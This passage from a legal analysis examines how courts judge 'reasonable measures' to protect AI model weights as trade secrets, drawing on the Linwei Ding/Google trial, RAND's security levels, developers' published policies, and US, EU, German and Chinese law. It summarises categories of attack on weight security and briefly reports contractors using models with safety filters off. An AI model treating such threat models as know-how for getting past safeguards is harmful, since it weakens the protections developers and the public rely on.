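Google's monitoring did catch a later upload. On December 2, 2023, while in China, Ding sent 66 more files to a second personal account. Some contained information about Google employees, and the security team suspected he might be planning to leave and recruit colleagues. A senior investigator, Bradley Fuller, questioned him by video on December 8. Ding said he was not looking for another job and had kept the files as evidence of his work. He then signed a statement that he had searched his devices and accounts and permanently deleted any nonpublic Google information.

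Fuller closed the case. Records of the earlier uploads were already in Google's logs, and investigators found them three weeks later when they searched Ding's network history. A search on December 8 would have taken little effort, because Google had to check only one named employee rather than its whole staff.

Ding was in China during the interview, where it was 1 a.m. That day and on two others that week, an intern scanned Ding's badge at a Google building in the United States to make it look as though Ding was there. The location alert should have caught this mismatch, but The Wire China reports that Google failed to flag it. The intern testified that it was not uncommon for employees to swipe badges for one another after Google began requiring them to return to the office, so a badge record, like an access log, does not identify the person who used the credentials.

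Google learned of the business in China only because someone outside the company reported Ding's Beijing presentation. The source of the tip is not publicly known. About an hour after receiving it, Google suspended his network access. The next morning Ding went to the office and deleted thousands of copied files from his work laptop before Google locked it remotely. The logs recorded the deletions, and the FBI later found more than 1,000 of Google's confidential files in his first personal account.

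The mistakes in December 2023 probably had little bearing on whether the documents were trade secrets, though they look bad for Google. The theft counts cover June 2022 to April 2023, so the measures in force then mattered most. By the time Fuller closed his investigation, Ding had held the documents for more than seven months. The defense could still use the episode to suggest that Google's controls had never worked as well as the indictment described.

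### Labels and 160,000 readers

Ding's lawyers argued that the documents met no part of the legal definition of a trade secret. In opening statements, defense lawyer Lora Krsulich told jurors that Google had already published much of the technology in patents, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* (2026). She also said that the documents had little value without the billions of dollars Google had spent on its infrastructure, and compared taking one to taking a single piece of a complex puzzle.

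The defense's best evidence on protection was the number of people with access. More than 160,000 people could open many of the 105 documents, according to the closing argument reported in Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026). Job duties cannot have limited access to those documents much, which is hard to reconcile with the allegation that only employees with related duties could see the secrets. Google may have restricted some of the documents and not others. On December 28, 2023, its intranet blocked Ding from opening certain documents, so it did have working limits on some of its files.

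If each of those people had a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of accidentally exposing a file, as in the earlier hypothetical, Google should expect about 16 accidental exposures a year. That would badly weaken a case like Rockwell's, which had no direct proof of theft. It did less harm to the case against Ding because the logs recorded who had copied the documents and when. The logs partly made up for weak access control, but only in proving theft.

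The defense also attacked Google's confidentiality labels. Some of the 105 documents carried no notice, while Google had marked an image of a cartoon "Confidential". Grant Fondo, another of Ding's lawyers, told jurors, "No one seemed to know what the system was." Readers cannot rely on inconsistent labels to tell a secret from an ordinary file.

However, Ding's messages made it harder for him to claim confusion. In August 2022, Rongshu's chairman, Yuan Ye, asked him whether a Google document library was subject to confidentiality requirements. Ding replied that the documents were, but that a person's knowledge was not once they had left the job. The reply is strong evidence of what Ding understood but weaker evidence of Google's measures, because he could have learned that the documents were confidential from his employment agreement, training or common sense.

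### The limits on James Pooley's testimony

The jury had to decide whether Google's access rules and labels were reasonable without hearing an expert assess them. In December 2025, Judge Vince Chhabria partly granted the government's motion to exclude testimony from the defense's expert, trade-secret lawyer James Pooley. MLex's *US partially wins bid to bar IP expert testimony* (2025) quotes the ruling, which allowed Pooley to testify about "best practices relating to trade secret protection" and the trade-offs companies face in designing their protections. He could not testify about Google's own practices or about what Google did after it learned of the copying, which Chhabria considered beyond the scope of appropriate expert opinion.

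Under this ruling, an expert could tell jurors that careful companies label documents consistently and limit who can read them, but not that Google had failed to do so. The defense had to draw that conclusion itself from documents and its questioning of Google's witnesses, as Fondo did in his closing argument. The permitted testimony could also have helped the government, because an expert's explanation that every restriction slows down engineers makes it easier to defend a company's choice to leave some documents open, much as Posner defended Rockwell's decision to allow copying.

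The ruling does not bind other judges, and some may let an expert compare an owner directly with similar companies. But a developer that sues over stolen weights should prepare for a judge who takes Chhabria's view. Before such a judge, its expert would describe what good weight security involves, and its engineers would have to prove what the developer did.

### The verdict and the 97 unproven secrets

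After an 11-day trial and about three hours of deliberation, the jury convicted Ding on January 29, 2026, of seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage, which is stealing a trade secret with the intent or knowledge that the theft will benefit a foreign government or its agents. Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026) notes that the defense had "hinged in large part" on arguing that the documents did not meet the legal definition of a trade secret, including its requirement of reasonable measures.

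The jury convicted Ding on 14 counts, but it also had to mark which documents it believed were trade secrets he had stolen. According to the defense's motion for an acquittal or a new trial, quoted in MLex's *Former Google AI engineer Ding seeks new trial* (2026), the jury found 97 of the 112 alleged secrets unproven. Each theft count covered one category of secrets, so the remaining 15 presumably include at least one from every category.

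The total of 112 is seven more than the 105 documents that prosecutors presented. The form may have also listed the seven categories, but this is a guess.

It is unknown why the 97 items failed. According to Bloomberg Government's description of the form, jurors marked the items that were both trade secrets and stolen. An unmarked item could therefore mean that the information was already public or had no value as a secret, that Google had protected it poorly, or that prosecutors had not proved the theft. On June 29, 2026, Chhabria refused to acquit Ding on the theft counts or order a new trial. The passage of his order quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026) concerns Ding's intent to benefit himself and his company. No published account of the order appears to identify which element failed for the 97 items.

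Poor protection could plausibly explain why some of the 97 other secrets were not proven, but the company-wide measures alone cannot be the reason, because Google's guards, sign-in rules and employment agreements also covered the 15 proven secrets. If jurors found the protection too weak, they must have relied on something that differed between documents, such as the labels or the number of readers. Patents and commercial value also differed between documents, so the pattern does not favor poor protection over those explanations.

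The jurors may also have had too little time to examine each item closely, since three hours for 112 items allows just over a minute and a half each. They could have agreed on the clearest examples in each category and stopped there.

In the reply quoted in MLex's *Former Google AI engineer files reply in support of new trial* (2026), the defense blamed the result on an "overambitious" prosecution that left gaps in the evidence on essential elements. Prosecutors maintained that the evidence overwhelmingly supported the verdict. MLex's *US DOJ opposes former Google AI engineer Ding's new trial request* (2026) reports that they also rejected the defense's argument that they had to identify "particular portions" of each document as secret. A design document may mix secret details with facts from a published patent. An owner of weights could avoid much of that dispute by pointing to one exact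 file.

### Acquittal, sentence and appeal

On August 20, 2026, Chhabria acquitted Ding of all seven espionage counts and let the theft convictions stand. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quotes his reasoning that the evidence showed only that by late 2023, months after the uploads, Ding intended to make money from the Chinese government. Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026) reports that on September 1 Chhabria sentenced him to one day less than a year in prison, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution. Ding is appealing his conviction. In October the State Department sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

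The espionage acquittal did not concern Google's security, but the appeal might if Ding again argues that Google failed to take reasonable measures. The appeals court would then decide only whether a rational jury could have found the measures reasonable, so a ruling against Ding would not mean the court endorsed Google's security.

### What the verdict can prove about security

In a general verdict, the jury finds the defendant guilty or not guilty without giving reasons. The law firm Maynard Nexsen tells employers in *Lessons Learned From Prosecution of Google Employee for Theft of Trade Secrets* that the jury "did not accept" Ding's argument about Google's protections. That inference is sound for the 15 proven secrets, because jurors who followed the law must have agreed unanimously that Google had taken reasonable measures to protect them. The jury may have accepted the argument entirely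 for the other 97.

Chhabria's rulings add some support. He overturned half of the convictions for lack of evidence but kept the theft convictions, which the defense had also challenged. He must have thought that a rational jury could find every element of theft, including reasonable measures. That standard is easy to meet, because a judge reviewing a guilty verdict must view the evidence in the government's favor.

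The verdict does not show which of Google's measures persuaded the jurors, so a developer cannot cite it to prove that two-factor sign-in and an employment agreement are enough, or that a document can have 160,000 potential readers and remain a trade secret. The 15 proven secrets may have been the ones with the fewest readers and the clearest labels. A jury verdict also sets no precedent, so another jury could reach the opposite result on the same facts.

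Ding's conduct may have influenced the jurors too. Besides hearing about the badge scheme, they heard an FBI agent testify that Ding had used a fake email account to impersonate a Google vice president he had listed as a reference, according to a trial summary in Law360's *USA v. Ding*. Jurors who hear such evidence may have little patience for complaints about Google's labels. A rival company that hired an engineer without knowing what he had taken would be a more sympathetic defendant and could make the same complaints more persuasively.

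The jury did not decide whether Google's security was good. Nicholas Eftimiades, a former Defense Intelligence Agency official who tracks Chinese economic espionage, told The Wire China that the company's handling of its insider threat was "horrific." The jury could agree with him and still convict, because reasonable measures can fail. Google had controls, contracts and training in place before Ding uploaded anything, but it did not detect him for more than a year and a half, and then only because of a stranger's tip.

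A civil suit over stolen weights could produce a more informative verdict, because the judge can ask jurors separately on the verdict form whether the developer took reasonable measures to protect its secrets. If the developer claims only one weight file as a trade secret, their answer would apply directly to the security around that file.

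## Published security levels and company commitments as evidence

The defense expert in *Ding* could tell jurors about good security practice in general but could not evaluate Google's security. In a suit over model weights, both sides could also cite published scales for rating weight security and developers' commitments to secure their own weights. These documents were not written for trade-secret trials, and most of them can help either side.

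### RAND's five levels

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) sets out what it would take to protect weights from increasingly capable thieves. It draws on interviews with 32 experts, including security staff at AI companies and government specialists, and lists 38 attack vectors, or ways for a thief to get closer to the weights, in nine categories. Four cover ordinary hacking: running unauthorized code, stealing credentials, undermining the access-control system, and bypassing it, for example by finding a less secure copy of the weights. The other five are exploiting flaws specific to AI systems, using unusual routes into data or networks (such as wiretaps), breaking in physically, attacking through suppliers, and bribing, extorting or planting staff.

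The researchers also defined five classes of attacker, from amateurs to the most capable states. With the experts' help, they scored how likely each class was to succeed with each attack vector, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). A defense first appears at the security level matching the weakest class that scored above 1. If criminals score 1 for an attack and a leading intelligence service scores 3, the defense first appears at SL4. Eight of the 38 vectors were realistic only for the top two classes. Each level also includes everything required at the levels below it.

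| Level | Attackers it should stop | Main measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | Access control, least privilege, multi-factor sign-in, an access log, best-effort encryption |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, managed encryption keys, hardware security keys, tracking of copies, external security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Central storage on dedicated devices, interfaces that resist copying, approval by several people, an insider-threat program, two independent layers of defense |
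| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-level attackers | Isolated storage, hardware limits on outgoing data, confidential computing, hardware protection for logs, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, protection equal to that for top-secret intelligence, eight independent layers |

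In 2024 RAND considered SL5 "currently not possible" and expected that reaching it would require help from the national security community.

The scale measures how hard the weights are to steal, which is only part of what courts consider. RAND's summary of the levels doesn't list confidentiality agreements, which were the best predictor of success in Almeling and colleagues' study of federal cases. A developer could have every measure in the table up to SL3 and still lose, as Turret Labs did, because it lacked any promise of confidentiality.

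The security level also has to cover the kind of defendant accused of taking the weights. Most trade-secret defendants are the owner's employees or business partners, but RAND left insiders out of the threat model for SL2. SL3 is the first level meant to stop an engineer who copies the weights before leaving for a rival.

### The SL5 draft and a scale for training methods

Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, published preliminary requirements for the top level, SL5. They belong to the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit that wants developers to have the option of reaching SL5 by 2028 or 2029. They assume an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 highly skilled people, years to work and a budget of up to $1 billion.

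Under the draft, a developer would keep its most sensitive weights in "weight enclaves", isolated zones inside a network that has no outside connection. A physical limit on bandwidth would stop anyone from sending the weights out even if every other defense failed, so large transfers between enclaves would require encrypted physical media. Staff would go through five grades of vetting, and even those with the highest clearance would work in pairs in the most sensitive areas.

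A defendant could point out that the draft acknowledges contributions from OpenAI's chief information security officer (CISO) and Anthropic's deputy CISO, and ask why the two companies had not followed it. But Thiergart and colleagues caution that the people they thank do not necessarily endorse everything in the draft. They also describe some of the requirements as "significant departures from current day standard practice", and they concentrate on buildings and hardware that take years to prepare. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo calls for a national program to reach that level, which supports a developer's argument that no court should expect a private company to reach it alone.

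RAND has since extended its framework from weights to training methods. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) identifies 44 attack vectors for these methods and defines a separate set of five levels, ISL1 to ISL5. A training method is harder to guard than a weight file because it exists in code, documents, chat messages and researchers' heads, and someone can reveal it in conversation. The main defense is compartmentalization, or dividing the information so that few people know all of it.

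Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think a developer may reasonably choose SL4 for its weights and only ISL2 for its methods. That choice matters in court because jurors may have to decide on each claimed secret separately. In xAI's suit against OpenAI, for example, excellent security around the Grok weights would have proved little about how xAI protected the training techniques in dispute.

### What the developers have promised

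In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July 8, Anthropic promises to "maintain or improve on" the ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) safeguards. The policy mentions RAND's SL4 only in industry-wide recommendations for models that could replace scarce experts in developing new biological weapons or could automate AI research. Anthropic says it cannot unconditionally commit to following those recommendations on its own.

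In a risk report from February 2026, Anthropic listed ten notable controls that protect its weights. Many of them match the six checks described earlier. A second employee has to approve access, only company-managed devices can connect, and staff sign in with hardware keys. Users of privileged accounts have to sign in again every hour. Other controls limit how fast data can leave sensitive systems and prevent anyone from saving the weights to outside storage.

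Under ASL-3, Anthropic aims for weights to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". It does not extend this aim to state programs that specifically target Anthropic, about ten non-state groups with state-level resources, or sophisticated insiders. It defines a sophisticated insider as someone who has persistent access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access. Read literally, this definition covers every employee whose job involves handling weights.

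Anthropic also publishes a roadmap of security goals, which its policy describes as "not hard commitments". In the October 19, 2026 version, Anthropic aims to complete a "strong majority" of the listed security improvements by July 1, 2027, but adds that it "cannot assure a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers".

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires a "High" standard of security for models that reach its "High" level of dangerous capability. The standard covers threat modeling, layered defenses, access management and independent audits, but does not refer to RAND's levels. OpenAI promised to halt development of models at the next level, "Critical", until it had specified a suitable security standard.

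Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses RAND's scale more directly. The September 2025 version recommends security at about SL3 for models that substantially accelerate AI research and SL4 for models that can fully automate it. These recommendations are for the whole industry, so a defendant would have trouble presenting them as promises that Google broke.

### Using the levels in expert testimony

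Under Rule 703 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, an expert may base an opinion on material that others in the field would reasonably rely on, even if the material is inadmissible. If an expert testifies that a publication is a reliable authority, Rule 803(18) also lets a lawyer read passages from it to the jury, although the jury does not receive it as an exhibit. RAND's report has a good chance of qualifying because it drew on a broad group of specialists and was peer reviewed.

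Even a judge who takes Chhabria's view should let an expert explain the levels to the jury. The hypothetical developer moved its weights out of shared storage and cut the number of people who could read them from 1,500 to 40. Its expert could explain that central storage, approval by more than one person and interfaces that prevent copying all appear at SL3. Jurors would then have an outside source for the claim that these were serious precautions, which answers the objection from *Opus* about uniform protection.

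The opposing lawyer would then quote the warning that the levels are "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime". RAND offered them to inform security teams' decisions, and an organization may reach the same goal by other means. A developer that lacks one of the listed measures could also cite this warning, which would help it at least as much as it would hurt a developer that has them all.

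An expert witness can rely more on the lower levels of RAND's scale than on the higher ones. RAND's experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2, differed over details of SL3, and disagreed fundamentally about SL4 and SL5. Some believed that the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others believed that nothing would seriously hinder the most capable states. A defense expert who testifies that a developer needed SL4 will therefore have to explain why some of RAND's experts disagreed.

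The experts also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted on limiting access to the low tens of people, while others thought this unnecessary or impractical. The developer could cite that disagreement to defend having originally given 1,500 people access.

### Industry custom and The T.J. Hooper

Published levels and commitments can also be evidence of industry custom. RAND noted in 2024 that many organizations had already adopted many of its measures, especially at the lower levels. Anthropic's list of controls shows that at least one leading developer considered a second approval and hardware keys practical. If several competitors publish similar lists, a developer without those controls will have to explain why it left them out.

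The classic authority on custom is *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). In March 1928, two tugs were towing coal barges up the Atlantic coast when they met a gale off New Jersey, and two of the barges sank. Radio stations had broadcast storm warnings, and several other tugs had taken shelter, but these two had no working radio receivers. Their owner could point out that most tug companies did not supply receivers.

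Judge Learned Hand accepted that common practice is often prudent. But he wrote that an entire industry "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices", so a court must make the final decision. Receivers were cheap and reasonably reliable by 1928, and a warning would have kept the tugs in port.

The same reasoning applies to trade secrets with some adjustment, because the tug owner's carelessness destroyed other people's property, while a developer that neglects its weights mainly harms itself. But when a precaution is cheap and widely available, Hand's reasoning and Posner's balancing of cost and benefit lead to much the same answer. Hardware security keys are such a precaution, as the radio receivers were, so a developer without them could not excuse itself by pointing to competitors that were also careless.

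Hand faulted the tug owner for not using radio receivers, which were already on sale. The SL5 measures are expensive and slow research down, and some of the necessary hardware does not yet exist. Gekker and colleagues call protecting weights against the strongest adversaries one of the hardest problems in AI security. Hand's reasoning therefore gives little support to a defendant who argues that the developer should have invented the missing hardware.

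Industry custom can also help the developer. If its controls match those of its main competitors, it has evidence that people with money at stake and good knowledge of the risks considered such controls adequate. That evidence is persuasive but not conclusive, because the competitors may all have made the same mistake.

### Ohio's reward for following a framework

No American trade-secret statute provides that an owner who follows a named framework has taken reasonable measures. Ohio's Data Protection Act of 2018 shows what such a provision could look like. Under the Act, a business sued in tort on the claim that its poor security led to a breach of personal information has a defense if it created, maintained and complied with a written security program that reasonably conforms to a listed framework. The list includes the Cybersecurity Framework and two more detailed catalogs from the US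 standards agency NIST, the federal FedRAMP program for cloud services, and the ISO 27000 standards.

The program may be simpler for a small business or for less sensitive data. When the publisher revises a framework, the business has a year to comply with the new version. The legislature declared that it was not creating a minimum standard, so a business is not liable merely because it follows no framework.

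The act does not help a developer that sues over stolen weights. It gives a defense to a company sued for losing other people's data, but in a trade-secret case the company that lost the data is the plaintiff. Weights are also not personal information. Ohio's version of the Uniform Trade Secrets Act requires efforts that are reasonable under the circumstances and does not list frameworks that would meet that standard.

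A developer can still argue by analogy. RAND's SL3 includes NIST's Special Publication 800-171, and SL4 includes FedRAMP's High standards, both drawn from frameworks on Ohio's list. A developer at either level could argue that a state legislature considered conformity with such a framework enough to defeat a negligence claim. That should carry some weight with a judge who has little other guidance. But the Ohio defense requires a business to actually follow its security program, so a certificate obtained two years before the theft would be weak support.

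### A developer's own words

Under Rule 801(d)(2), a party may use its opponent's own statements against it without a hearsay bar. A defendant can therefore quote a developer's published policy as proof that the statements in it are true, but the developer cannot use this rule for its own statements. To prove, for example, that it requires a second approval, the developer needs testimony from an engineer who knows the system, or records that are admissible on another basis.

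The developer can use its policy to prove notice even if the policy is inaccurate. A rival that recruits Anthropic's engineers would struggle to claim it did not know that Anthropic considers its weights secret, because Anthropic has published how it guards them. This is useful against someone who was never an employee and never signed an agreement. It would not have helped xAI, because a recruiter can know that a company guards its weights without knowing that a particular slide contains a trade secret.

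A detailed policy also gives the defendant a list of things to check. In 2024 Anthropic published what it called non-binding plans for ASL-3 security. The plans included removing persistent high-level access to the weights, setting up an insider-threat program and planting fake weights to expose intruders. In discovery, a defendant would ask the head of security when the company completed each item.

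Missing a security goal should not by itself defeat a company's claim, since Rockwell got its trial even though it never enforced its rule on returning drawings. A negligence case, *Wal-Mart Stores v. Wright* (2002), offers a further argument. A customer had slipped on a puddle, and the trial judge told jurors to treat the store's own safety rules as evidence of what it considered ordinary care. The Indiana Supreme Court ruled that this was a mistake, because a company may set itself a higher standard than the law does. Holding companies legally to their own higher standards would make it safest for them to promise nothing.

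The reason for missing a goal also matters. Anthropic had planned to finish the first phase of an experiment with extreme security practices by May 15, 2026. That month, it moved the date to September 30, saying it wanted the same staff to work on broader security improvements first. In October it reported that it had largely finished but had not focused on the matching physical controls. A developer that publishes such trade-offs as it makes them can show jurors that it was weighing costs against benefits, as Posner's test requires, which would be harder for a developer that quietly dropped the goal. One that failed to enforce a basic rule, such as ending access when people leave, could not use the argument from *Wal-Mart*, because the law probably requires that much anyway.

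Developers can lower this risk by promising less. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) was a "public commitment" not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Since February 2026, Anthropic has separated the protections it promises to keep from the goals it hopes to reach. This gives a defendant less to quote, but a goal is weaker evidence than a promise that the developer took reasonable secrecy measures.

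### Admitting that some attackers would succeed

Suppose a trusted Anthropic engineer copied the weights and took them to a rival. The defense would read the jury Anthropic's own statements that sophisticated insiders are out of scope and that defending against them requires "security investments beyond what we've currently achieved". It could then argue that Anthropic had chosen not to protect its weights from the people most likely to take them.

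The timing would strengthen the argument, because the defense would say that Anthropic lowered its security standard just before it had to meet it. Until May 2025, the only insiders that Anthropic explicitly excluded were "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". On May 14 it extended the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. That same month it put ASL-3 into effect for Claude Opus 4, as Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes.

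Anthropic's best reply is that the exclusion has no bearing on whether it was trying to keep a commercial secret, because ASL-3 is meant to prevent catastrophic misuse and the company explained the change in those terms. It was concerned about large numbers of people using an unguarded model to make weapons. Anthropic judged that this was more likely to happen through a jailbreak, a prompt that gets around a model's safeguards, than through theft, and that the few employees capable of stealing the weights did not change the risk much.

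The company can add that it still has controls against an attacker it puts out of scope. The second approval, the logs and the limits on outgoing data apply to trusted engineers too, as does any confidentiality agreement they signed. If the defense reads only the exclusion to the jury, Rule 106 lets Anthropic require that the jury hear the list of controls at the same time, even over a hearsay objection.

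A developer's admission that it could not stop state attackers is easier to defend. The law does not require extreme measures, and few companies of any kind claim that they can stop a determined intelligence service. A developer that states which attackers it could not stop also shows that it studied the risks and chose its precautions deliberately.

The reply is weaker for insiders, because a company can do a lot to guard against them at moderate cost. If discovery showed that Anthropic had relied on the exclusion to skip cheap precautions, such as reviewing the logs of people with persistent access, its stated reasons would not help much. A developer that excludes insiders from its safety policy should therefore explain how it guards against them in a separate document written for trade-secret purposes.

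Anthropic's reports also disclose lapses. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes one that the company disclosed, in which contractors obtained a key and used its models outside their assigned work. The access lasted several weeks, and Anthropic learned of it from an outside tip in April 2026. A defendant would compare this with Google's failure to notice Ding. Anthropic could answer that it contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning of it, that nobody took any weights, and that using a model is different from holding a copy.

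### Anthropic's registration statement

Before selling shares to the public, a company must file a registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission, and investors can sue over material misstatements in it. Jurors may therefore take it more seriously than a page on the company's website. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* is dated October 26, 2026.

*Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned investors its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity." A defendant could argue that a company which believes this should guard its weights far more closely than an ordinary business guards its secrets. Anthropic could reply that trade-secret law concerns the secret's value to its owner, not the harm a thief might do to the public. That reply has merit, but "under the circumstances" is a broad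 phrase, and some jurors will think it covers the danger to the public.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads Anthropic's core plan in the filing as using AI to build better AI, with the claim that the company will lose to its rivals if the plan fails. This is good evidence that the weights have economic value. But Mowshowitz also notes that Anthropic has $131 billion on hand, which makes it hard for the company to argue that a precaution was too expensive. It would do better to emphasize lost productivity, which money alone does not remove.

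Companies that go public also commonly warn investors that their trade-secret protections may fail. Such a warning is a weak admission, because even reasonable measures can fail.

### Documents that law or agreement requires

Voluntary policies like Anthropic's became a foundation for regulation in California, New York and the European Union, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. These laws call for written descriptions of security, which can also become evidence in trade-secret cases.

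California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million and a model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the developer secures "unreleased model weights" (presumably weights it has not made public) against unauthorized transfer by insiders or outsiders. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about compliance with the framework. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

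These duties make an SB 53 framework better evidence than a voluntary policy. A developer that follows its framework can say it kept to a security plan the law required. Breaking the framework also looks worse than missing a goal on a roadmap. The statute does not set a minimum level of security, though, so a developer could comply fully with a weak plan. Developers may leave trade secrets and sensitive security details out of the published version, but they must keep the unredacted text for five years, and a defendant will ask for it.

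Anthropic addresses SB 53 in compliance documents separate from its voluntary policy, so its lawyers need to ensure that both describe the same security. If the accounts differ, a defendant will ask which one was true on the day of the theft.

SB 53 also requires developers to report certain incidents to the state, but a theft of weights counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. A rival's secret copying would normally not qualify. Anthropic (2026) proposed legislation in June 2026 that would count any unauthorized exfiltration of a covered model's weights as a critical safety incident. Such a reporting duty would create an official record of when the developer discovered the theft, which could help establish when the three-year period for suing began.

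The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Under its safety and security chapter, published in July 2025, a developer defines a security goal that names the attackers it intends to stop. These must include outsiders who do not work for a state, as well as insiders. The code also lists protections for unreleased weights, but a developer may substitute other measures that achieve the same purpose.

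In an American court, the code could support an expert's opinion, and a signatory's security goal would be a party statement. Anthropic has signed the code, so a defendant might contrast the code's duty to plan for insiders with ASL-3, which excludes sophisticated insiders. The two are compatible if Anthropic's goal covers ordinary insiders but not the most capable ones, though a witness would have to explain this to a jury.

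The White House accord of September 29, 2026, a set of voluntary commitments between President Trump and leading AI companies, may eventually produce more independent evidence. Reuters reported on December 3 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. Until then, it is unclear how closely the auditors will examine weight security.

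An outside auditor who tests the controls on the weights could be a better witness than the company's head of security, who has an obvious interest in calling them adequate. Defendants would ask who chose and paid the auditor, which systems the audit covered, and whether the auditor checked that the controls worked or only that the company had written them down. They would also ask for the weaknesses the auditor found. After the Capital One ruling, a developer would struggle to withhold those findings as legal work product. An audit that a company has promised the government is even harder to present as preparation for litigation than a breach report.

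## How the European Union, China and Japan weigh the same measures

A developer with offices, servers and rivals in several countries may have to sue over stolen weights outside the United States. The EU, China and Japan all base their tests on the TRIPS agreement, which binds members of the World Trade Organization and protects secret information only if its holder has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. The tests differ, however, so the same access limits, encryption and logs can satisfy one but be harder to defend under another.

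### The EU directive and a German carton maker

The EU's *Directive (EU) 2016/943* repeats the TRIPS wording. Under Article 2(1)(c), the person lawfully in control of the information must have taken "reasonable steps under the circumstances" to keep it secret. The definition names no particular measures. Each member state applies the directive through its own statute, and Germany's took effect on April 26, 2019.

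Germany's Federal Labour Court, the Bundesarbeitsgericht, applied that statute in *Geschäftsgeheimnisse* (2024). The employer made filling machines for food and drinks and about 34 billion carton sleeves a year for them. In 2015 one of its technology managers used a false name to email the shareholders of a potential competitor performance data for the machines and the exact dimensions and tolerances of the sleeves. The employer found out in 2018, after he had left, and sued to stop him from passing on more.

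The employer lost, although it said it shared the data only with staff who needed it, told all employees that the information was valuable and confidential, controlled entry to its premises, and had adequate IT security. Under German law, the owner must explain which measures it took and why they were appropriate. The lower court had found these measures too weak for the economic value the employer claimed. No contract clause covered the specific information, the employer had no system of checks, and it described its IT security too vaguely for anyone to assess. Bird & Bird's *Increased requirements for owners of trade secrets* notes that the employer had particular difficulty proving the measures it cited.

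The federal judges could review this assessment only for legal errors, and the employer had not challenged it. The ruling is therefore weak evidence of how much technical security German law requires, though it is better evidence of how much detail an owner has to give. In an American court, the same general claims might well have survived a motion to dismiss.

The manager's contract contained a confidentiality clause, but it covered every internal matter he learned about at work and had no end date. The court held the clause void because it restricted his freedom to work elsewhere too much. After a job ends, a confidentiality duty can cover at most specifically identified secrets. The Cologne Regional Labour Court had also rejected such a clause in 2019. Norton Rose Fulbright's *Protection of know how and confidentiality clauses in employment contracts* notes that many employers have always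 put similarly broad clauses in their standard contracts. An American developer that uses its standard agreement for engineers in Germany should add a clause that names the model weights.

In practice, the ruling also affects weights and training methods differently. A former employee without a valid non-compete agreement may generally use what he remembers, including trade secrets, in his next job. He may be able to remember a training method if it fits in a few sentences, but he can't memorize 400 billion weights.

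The relevant date also differs. Because an injunction concerns future conduct, in Germany the information must still qualify as a trade secret when the last court decides the case. A developer that relaxed its controls on an older model during the lawsuit could therefore lose its injunction, even if its security was excellent on the day of the theft.

### China's lists of measures

China's Anti-Unfair Competition Law requires "corresponding" confidentiality measures. The Supreme People's Court explained this requirement in its 2020 provisions for civil trade-secret cases (*关于审理侵犯商业秘密民事案件适用法律若干问题的规定*). The provisions count algorithms, data and computer programs as technical information, a category that should cover model weights.

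Article 5 requires the owner to have taken reasonable measures before the alleged infringement. Judges consider the nature of the secret and of whatever it is stored on, the secret's commercial value, how recognizable the measures are, how well they match the secret, and whether the owner wanted to keep it confidential. The fourth factor resembles the objection in *Opus* to protecting everything the same way.

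Article 6 then lists kinds of measures that a court must accept:

- confidentiality agreements or contract clauses
- confidentiality requirements set out in rules, training or written notices
- limits on visitors to sensitive premises, or separate management of those premises
- marking, classifying, isolating, encrypting or sealing the secret, or limiting who can reach it
- restrictions on using, accessing, storing or copying it on computers, networks and software
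- requiring departing employees to return or destroy what they hold and to keep it confidential
- any other reasonable measure

One of these measures is enough if it would normally prevent a leak. The English summary in China IP Law Update omits this condition, which makes the requirement look easier to meet than it is.

China's market regulator issued rules on trade secrets in February 2026, after the legislature amended the competition law in 2025, and the rules took effect on June 1. According to the translation in China IP Law Update's *China’s State Administration for Market Regulation Releases Regulations* (2026), Article 9 adds tiered access, data anonymization and operation logs for remote work and cross-border collaboration. Article 10 treats an unauthorized upload to cloud storage outside the owner's control as an improper way to obtain a secret, which is what Linwei Ding did at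 Google.

These rules govern the regulator's own enforcement. The regulator can order infringers to stop and fine them up to 5 million yuan, but it cannot award damages. China IPR's *New Trade Secret Protection Rules in China* (2026) explains that the rules cannot expand the statute in civil or criminal cases, and that Chinese and foreign owners have rarely turned to the regulator.

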